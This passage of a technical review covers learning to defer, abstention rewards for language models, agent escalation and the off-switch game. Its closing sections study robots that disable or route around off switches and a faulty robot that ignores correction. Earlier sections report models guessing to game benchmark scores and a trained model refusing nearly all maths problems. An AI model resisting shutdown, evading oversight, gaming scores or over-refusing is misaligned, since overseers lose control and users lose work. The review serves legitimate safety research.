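Ordinary learning to defer assumes that the expert's answer m to an input x follows a fixed distribution P(m | x). Mou and colleagues replace this with P_t(m_t | x), where t is the position of the case in the sequence, such as the tenth X-ray of the day. The distribution of correct answers, P(y | x), stays the same, because the radiologist changes and the patients do not. The best rule keeps its form, except that the expert's chance of being right, now written a_t, changes with time. The system should defer when

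a_t ≥ max η_k.

In the example, the right side, the probability of the most likely class, stays at 0.8 while a_t falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Mou and colleagues call this change in order a temporal crossing. A rejector that sees only x makes the same decision before and after the crossing, so it is wrong either before or after. Drift without a crossing does no harm. If the radiologist's accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.85, deferring would still be right all day.

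Mou and colleagues keep the softmax surrogate and change only the deferral output. Their simpler version has a separate deferral output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases and also receives a signal for whether the expert's last answer was right. The training data supply that signal for every case, but in use the system can learn it only for the cases it defers. Between deferrals, it reuses the last result it has.

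For the main test, Mou and colleagues chose three CIFAR10H annotators whose accuracy changed sharply while they labeled 200 images. They converted each annotator's record into a 50-step curve and simulated an expert who followed it. The baseline was an ordinary system trained on the same data without the time information. The table gives the team's accuracy.

| Annotator's drift | Baseline | One output per step | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, no feedback |
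|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Early improvement, late decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The network in the last column gets no feedback on whether the expert was right, yet it does almost as well. So most of the gain comes from learning the curve during training, which helps only if the expert drifts in much the same way every session. The advantage shrank when the simulated expert departed from the curve. During an unexpected 15-point drop lasting five steps, the recurrent network's lead over the baseline fell from 3.3 to 2.4 points for the first annotator and from 0.9 to 0.15 for the third. In another test, the session ran ten steps longer than in training, and the third annotator was 10 points less accurate in the extra steps than at step 50. In those steps, the recurrent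 network did 1.6 points worse than the baseline.

Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers. The recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the baseline, though the last gain was within the margin of error. But they had drawn each curve from the same 200 answers, so the replay doesn't show how well the system would follow an annotator's next session. Drift this large is rare in the dataset. Only 18 of 2,571 annotators lost more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session, and nine of those failed the attention checks.

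A second test used chest X-rays from CheXpert and a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week, following a pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. When Mou and colleagues scaled the pattern to the accuracy of real CheXpert radiologists, between about 70% and 89%, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so an ordinary rejector might have done just as well. They amplified the drift until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and describe the result as a stress test. In that test, giving the rejector the time raised the average AUROC, the chance that the system ranks a random X-ray with a finding above a random one without it, from 0.792 to 0.837.

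### Noticing that the expert has recovered

Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that learns about the expert only from deferred cases can miss changes in the expert's performance. If it stops deferring to a radiologist whose accuracy has fallen to 70%, it gets no evidence when that accuracy returns to 90%. The remedy is to defer occasionally even when its current estimate of the radiologist's accuracy is too low to justify it.

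*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a system that learns when to defer to experts as they come and go. For each case, the system usually takes the action with the highest score, but with a small probability it picks at random from all the classes and all the experts then available. It receives feedback only on whether the action it took was right. The paper measures the system's regret, which is its extra loss compared with the best fixed linear rule in hindsight. Under certain assumptions, the expected regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average per case shrinks towards zero. Halving this bound on the average takes eight times as many cases, so the average may shrink slowly.

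Random choices are also a problem because, with ten classes and two experts, ten of the twelve possible choices are guesses at the answer rather than deferrals to an expert. A hospital could accept some unnecessary deferrals but not random diagnoses. However, the guarantee doesn't cover a system that explores only by deferring.

### When deferring tires the expert

In the simulations by Mou and colleagues, the expert tires at the same rate however many cases the system defers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a person who tires only from deferred cases. The person's accuracy rises at first as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. After the warm-up, each deferred case makes the person less accurate on later ones, an effect that ordinary learning to defer leaves out. A system may do better to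 handle a moderately hard case itself and keep the person fresh for a harder one.

Zhang and colleagues treat deferral as a reinforcement-learning problem. The policy's inputs are the current case and the number of cases deferred so far, and its reward is 1 for each correct final answer. During training, a penalty increases whenever the share of deferred cases is outside a set range, such as 55% to 65%. On four image datasets, they found this policy more accurate than four methods that assume human performance is constant, whatever share of cases the system deferred. The comparison favors their method because the simulated people tired in the way it assumes.

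### Sharing cases among a team

With several experts, the best rule for a single case is to defer to the expert most likely to be right, if that expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, derived surrogate losses that are consistent with this rule. But if one expert is best at everything, the rule sends that person every deferred case.

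Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign cases in batches instead, such as one day's fraud alerts. Let P(i, j) be the estimated probability that decision-maker j, who may be an expert or the classifier, gets case i right. Let A(i, j) be 1 if case i goes to j and 0 otherwise. A solver searches for the assignment with the largest total

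Σ P(i, j) · A(i, j),

where each case goes to exactly one decision-maker and no expert exceeds their limit for the batch. The limits can change daily without retraining.

Assigning cases one at a time can produce fewer correct decisions than assigning the whole batch together. In a small example, analyst A would be right with probability 0.95 on case 1 and 0.90 on case 2, and analyst B with probability 0.90 and 0.60. The classifier is worse than both, and each analyst has time for one case. Giving each case in order to the best available analyst sends case 1 to A and case 2 to B, for an expected 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

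Errors in fraud detection also have unequal costs. In the main setting that Alves and colleagues tested, a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm 0.057, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17.5 false alarms. They weight each training example by the cost of getting it wrong. If an application has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, accepting it costs 0.1 on average, while rejecting it costs 0.9 × 0.057 = 0.051. A model trained with these weights gives fraud a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.051) = 0.66, so it correctly favors rejection.

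The solver does not fully reflect the weights, because it adds up the resulting probabilities as if every case mattered equally. More money is at stake in an application that is probably fraudulent than in one that is probably honest, so the solver's assignment may not be the cheapest when analysts are scarce.

Alves and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated bank-account applications modeled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts. The analysts and the classifier each took about a tenth of the alerts. With the main cost ratio and the lower of two alert rates, the average cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the classifier alone and 4.0 for random assignment. A method that is based on Verma and colleagues' one-vs-all loss and moves to the next-best analyst when the best one is full averaged 3.63, and the new method averaged 3.40. The new method beat the one-vs-all method in five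 of six settings. In the sixth, where false alarms carried very little penalty, the new method did no better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, its estimates ranked the analysts' likelihood of being right worse than chance would. The two methods also model the analysts differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the solver.

Alves and colleagues warn that such a system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record would then look worse than a colleague's. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data as people change.

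### Scarce records and simulated experts

Verma and colleagues' losses use every expert's answer to every training case. For nine analysts and 10,000 cases, that is 90,000 answers, but a company's records usually contain only one analyst's decision per case. Alves and colleagues therefore train a single model for the whole team. It predicts from the case and the analyst's identity whether that analyst will be right, so one answer per case is enough. In their test, past alerts had gone to analysts at random. If a company has always assigned cases by specialty, its records contain little evidence of how an analyst would do on cases outside their specialty.

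Because suitable records are scarce, many researchers simulate the experts. All the results given here from Zhang and colleagues and from Alves and colleagues come from simulated people. The results from Mou and colleagues do too, except for the replay of three annotators' answers.

Simulated experts are often too simple. For example, the probability that Mou and colleagues' experts are right depends only on the time, so they miss an obvious image as often as a difficult one. Alves and colleagues made their analysts' errors depend on the details of each application, which is more realistic.

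The difference matters because people and classifiers tend to find the same cases hard. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred on all of the photographs. When people didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model would have got right and 50.5% of those it would have got wrong, which is about chance. A simulated expert whose errors are unrelated to the classifier's would do equally well on both groups, so the simulation would overstate how many of the classifier's errors deferral corrects.

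### How people decide after a deferral

Bondi and colleagues tested whether knowing about a deferral changes people's decisions by varying the message that came with each image. People were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when told nothing about the model. The researchers suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy. The researchers doubt that these effects would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

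In the experiment with clinicians mentioned earlier, deferral had a harmful effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians first decided three cases alone. For six more cases, one group saw all of an AI model's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The results for the conditions with withheld or wrong predictions were:

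| | Clinician alone | Wrong prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions caused, but it did not prevent the missed treatments. Clinicians missed 11 more of every hundred needed treatments after a deferral than when working alone, a statistically significant difference. Their overall accuracy also fell from 62% to 55%, but that change was not statistically significant. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice may account for part of the change.

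Every clinician in the deferral group had confirmed that a deferral meant the model was giving no opinion. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The predictions shown for the other conditions may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. Bondi and colleagues' participants had a single question to answer, so no other prediction could distract them.

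Experience with such tools may help clinicians after a deferral. Among clinicians who had never used one, the share of needed treatments they missed was 13 points higher after a deferral than when they worked alone, compared with only 2 points higher among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause. To learn how accurate experts will be on deferred cases, a developer therefore needs answers given after actual deferrals, with the same message and predictions on the screen that experts will see in use.

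## Rewarding a language model for admitting that it does not know

A language model usually has no separate rejector. "I don't know" is one of the responses it can write, and training makes that response more or less common depending on how its reward compares with the reward for a wrong answer. If nobody takes over after the model abstains, it has no expert to model and only has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

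### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A model whose best answer is right with probability p scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should answer however small p is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about one time in 365, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep inventing facts after developers have trained them not to because most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains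 invented facts.

Benchmarks matter even when nobody trains on them, because developers use them to choose between model versions. The later journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

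The repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, and score a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average. This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to

p > t.

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its probability of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 if it answers, and one that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.2. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t.

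Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, since the right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. Without a stated penalty, a benchmark can't fairly rank a cautious model against a bold one, because each can be best for some users.

Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on four leading models of late 2025, using a simple method for reducing errors in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered all four models' accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro going from 0.46 to 0.55.

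### Training with three reward values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such a score as the reward in reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to t = 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. With the three-valued reward, the average is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention scores 0, so it is above average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If eight responses include one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.5 and the model learns to abstain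 more on that question. If they include three right answers, one wrong one and four abstentions, the average is 0.25 and the model learns to abstain less.

The two-valued reward never favors abstention over a wrong answer, since both earn −1. In a group with no right answers, every response earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing. In a group with some right answers, abstentions earn less than the average. Wei and colleagues found that training with this reward soon reduced abstention to almost zero.

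They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents to consult. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
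| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Per hundred questions, TruthRL produced about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than the two-valued reward. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-valued reward was wrong on nearly all of them. TruthRL also helped on the other question sets. Averaged over all four sets, Llama's wrong answers with documents fell from 54.1% before training to 18.8%, and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Qwen's wrong answers without documents fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right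 answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of r for abstaining, and 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers, the threshold is (1 + r)/2:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

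The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but their score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counted as half a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore matches how much an abstention is worth, relative to right and wrong answers, when the model is in use.

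### Abstaining on everything

Training can also make a model abstain far too often. For R-Tuning, a supervised baseline, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong, and trained the model on the result. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike anything in the training data. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The model trained with TruthRL solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

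One likely reason for the difference is that R-Tuning fixes its labels before training begins, whereas TruthRL's reward depends on how often the model is currently right. When Wei and colleagues added fixed labels to TruthRL, giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had always got wrong, the score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They also attribute this drop to the labels not changing as the model learned.

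A reward that penalizes wrong answers can also favor constant abstention. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four question sets, TruthRL's score was slightly below zero for both models, with and without documents, while a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0. Qwen without documents abstained on 91.1% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. When a model is usually wrong and cannot tell which questions it would get right, abstaining on all of them is the best policy under this reward.

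A model that always abstains would also be hard to train out of it. If every response in a group is an abstention, they all earn 0, so none is above average and the algorithm gets no signal to change the model. A high penalty for wrong answers early in training, when the model still gets most questions wrong, makes it more likely that the model will end up always abstaining.

### Rewarding honest confidence

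TruthRL builds one confidence threshold into the model. The model could instead state its confidence as a number, so that whoever uses the answer can apply their own threshold. The difficulty is rewarding the model for stating that number honestly.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes an answer and a confidence s between 0 and 1, and its reward is

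1 − (s − 1)² if the answer is right,

−s² if the answer is wrong.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average Brier penalty is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on s, and it is smallest when s = p, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true probability of being right. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 0.9 gives 0.27 and stating 1 gives 0.2.

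The reward also encourages the model to give the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p. The Brier penalty alone would not encourage this, because a model could write an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could be exploited in this way.

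A scoring rule is called proper if it rewards honest confidence, but not every proper rule works here. The logarithmic score gives a reward of log s for a right answer and log(1 − s) for a wrong one, where s is the stated confidence. If this score replaces the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with confidence 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper rule works if the gap between its penalties for a right and a wrong answer is bounded and the reward for being right is large enough. A reward of 1 is enough for the Brier score, but no finite reward is enough for the logarithmic score.

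Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that each require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They compared the trained model with the same model trained on correctness alone, and with that second version paired with another 7B model that learned to predict whether its answers were right. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

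| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Calibration improved mostly because of the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model's error was only 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis.

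The calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. If all of that error were overconfidence, answers with a stated confidence of 0.80 would be right 59% of the time. They would pass a threshold of 0.75 and, at a penalty of 3, lose 0.64 points each on average. Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar pattern, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. A variant first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty had an error of 0.18 on the other subjects, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that step. Correctness-only training still gave worse calibration on unfamiliar questions, with an error of 0.46 after HotpotQA and 0.49 after mathematics.

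Good average calibration is also not enough for deciding when to abstain, as the character-recognition example showed. The model must state higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.67 on mathematics, where the second model trained for this purpose scored 0.78.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

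Some questions have no right answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on.

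The reward used in training is a plausible reason that models guess instead of admitting that they do not know. Damani and colleagues note that almost all successful training of this kind rewards only correctness, which favors guessing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A better reward may therefore only have to teach them to act on a distinction they already make.

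Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested in their 2026 paper, had the same weakness. The models abstained more when a question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 for errors, but they overestimated how often they were right. All four still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on everything. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

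### Handing over partway through a task

An agent that works in many steps can reconsider at each step whether to continue. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyzes a small "junior" model that can hand its task to a larger "senior" one while it is still writing an answer. The method, Bayesian self-escalation, keeps a running estimate b of the probability that the junior model will finish correctly. It bases b on signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, and uses past attempts with known results to convert these signals into a probability.

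Let g be the probability that the senior model is right, E the cost of escalating to it, L the cost of a wrong answer, k the cost of each further step by the junior model and n the number of steps left. Finishing the task costs nk + (1 − b)L on average, and escalating costs E + (1 − g)L. Escalating is cheaper when

b < g − E/L + nk/L.

In Shaikh's simulation, g = 0.9, E = 0.15, L = 1 and k = 0.002. The threshold is about 0.83 at the first of 40 steps and 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 at the last.

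This rule assumes that the agent must either escalate now or finish alone, but the agent can also take one more step, for a penalty of only 0.002, and decide with better evidence. In the simulation, the simple rule escalated 68% of tasks, and 93.4% of final answers were right. A rule that accounts for the value of waiting had thresholds below 0.1 until the last step. It escalated 40% of tasks, and 96.0% of final answers were right. Both accuracies are probably too high, because the simulated senior model does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

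The method depends on b being calibrated. Suppose that at the last step b is 0.8 but the true probability is 0.4. The agent finishes alone at an expected cost of 0.6, when escalating would have cost 0.25. Shaikh proves that at the break-even threshold the average excess cost is at most L times the average error in b. To test the effect of poor calibration, Shaikh gave up to 30% of the junior model's failures the same signals as its successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Because these failures looked like successes, the escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the junior model needed more help. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, since these failures have the same estimates as the successes.

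Shaikh also tried the method on 257 programming tasks with two Qwen2.5-Coder models, using a single fixed threshold. The junior model solved 62.3% alone and the senior model 80.9%. With escalation, the pair solved 74.7% while generating slightly less text than the junior model alone, because the junior model abandoned many failing attempts early. Deciding whether to escalate only after each attempt was complete took about 40% more text for similar accuracy. The test covers only one pair of models on one kind of task. The senior model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior model failed, and for part of each attempt the uncertainty signals hardly distinguished failures from successes.

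In *ReDAct*, by Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), a small model proposes each action, and if its uncertainty is above a threshold, a large model chooses that action instead. The small model then resumes at the next step. The best measure of uncertainty was perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words of its own proposal. Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 trial episodes to set the threshold so that the large model would act about five times per episode. The threshold therefore limits calls to the large model but doesn't take into account how bad a wrong action would be.

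ReDAct was tested on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Qwen3-80B alone completed 68.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%. When Qwen3-80B deferred its uncertain actions to GPT-5.2, about 15% of all steps, it completed 80.8%. Deferring at random steps gave 77.0%, so less than a third of the gain over Qwen3-80B alone came from choosing which steps to defer.

Those moments also tended to come late. In failing episodes, the small model's uncertainty grew as its mistakes accumulated, so many deferrals came after the damage. A late deferral is tolerable when a stronger model can recover from the mistakes, but it doesn't help if an earlier action was an irreversible payment. The threshold can also become miscalibrated, because Piatrashyn and colleagues set it using episodes that the small model played alone, and later situations differ from those episodes once the large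 model steps in. They found the effect small in their tests.

Both systems defer to a stronger model rather than to a person. The stronger model answers immediately and does not tire, so these results don't show how well the same thresholds would work with a human approver.

An agent's confidence that it is right also doesn't give it permission to act. As with outcome reward in the refund example, an agent that grew more confident under any of these rules would abstain or defer less often, even on decisions it was never authorized to make.

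## When an agent gains by letting a person decide: the off-switch and oversight games

An agent rewarded for outcomes asks for approval only when the approver is likely to improve the result. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied an extreme version of this choice, in which a robot can disable its own off switch. A robot with almost any goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. They asked when a robot that tries to do what a person wants would leave the switch alone.

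### The incentive to wait

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. It moves first and has three options:

- **Act**, without giving the human a chance to stop it. This is worth U.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Wait**, which means announcing the action and letting the human decide. If the human allows it, the result is U. If the human presses the switch, the result is 0.

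The robot's payoff is the human's payoff. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. If the robot doesn't wait, it has to choose between acting and switching off without knowing U, and the better of the two is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

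Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's gain from letting the person decide is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The gain is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

In the refund example without the ask cost, U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −40 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0, the same as switching off. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so Δ is 8.

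The agent's incentive to wait depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If the switch were pressed at random half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth half of E[U], which is never better than the better of acting immediately and switching itself off.

Δ shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.5 and waiting 9.9, so Δ is only 0.4. If the robot is certain of +10, both are worth 10 and Δ is 0. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch or to preserve it, and any penalty for asking would make it act alone.

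### When the human makes mistakes

If the human sometimes errs, Δ can be negative. A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 gets 10 by acting, but an average of only 9.5 by waiting for a human who wrongly stops it 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

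A robot that is less sure its action is good can tolerate more human error and still gain by waiting. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. With an 80% chance of +10, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 8e = 8 − 16e, which is positive as long as the human is right more than half the time. With a 95% chance, acting is worth 7.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 11.5e, so acting is better once e is above about 17%. If the human errs 20% of the time, the robot therefore does better by waiting in the first case but by acting in the second.

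People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. At β = 10, the human allows an action worth +10 73% of the time and one worth −40 only 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.7 in the first example. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

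Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those corrections were random. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot's uncertainty and the human's responsiveness together outweigh that loss.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about the shape of the robot's belief and the pattern of the human's mistakes. They treated an erring human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G from a good action, the average loss L from a bad one, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides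 correctly about good and bad actions. Waiting is worth

p r₊ G − (1 − p)(1 − r₋) L,

so acting is better than waiting when

p(1 − r₊) G > (1 − p) r₋ L.

(The paper's statement of the theorem has a misprint. This version follows from its proof.) The left side is the value of the good actions that the human would wrongly block, and the right side is the harm from the bad ones that the human would stop. If the human blocks 10% of good actions and catches half of the bad ones, with the same stakes of 10 and 40, then at p = 0.8 the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 4, so the robot should wait. At p = 0.99, the left side is 0.99 and the right side is 0.2, so it should act. The approver in the refund example never blocked a good proposal, so only the ask cost could make asking worse than acting.

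A designer could keep the robot deferring by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but the robot then does less good. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related finding by Milli and colleagues that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human's preferences can serve that human better than one that always obeys.

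### A robot with the wrong model of human values

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct given its evidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a case in which they are not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals while trying to serve them.)

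In Carey's example, the human's wishes depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A correctly built robot infers θ from the human's instructions. But there is a 0.1 probability that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human communicates about θ.

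In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and another action at 54.

Programming the robot to obey the switch unconditionally helps. The human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot starts on the risky one, which yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But this fails if the faulty robot can find a route on which the switch is never available. Carey tried two ways to remove the robot's motive for taking such a route. A large reward for shutting down made even the working robot shut down, so it achieved nothing. A shutdown reward equal to what the robot expected to earn by continuing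 worked only if avoiding the switch reduced the robot's reward. If avoiding the switch brought even a tiny benefit, such as reusable parts from it, the faulty robot avoided it. The flat reward in the refund example has the same weakness.

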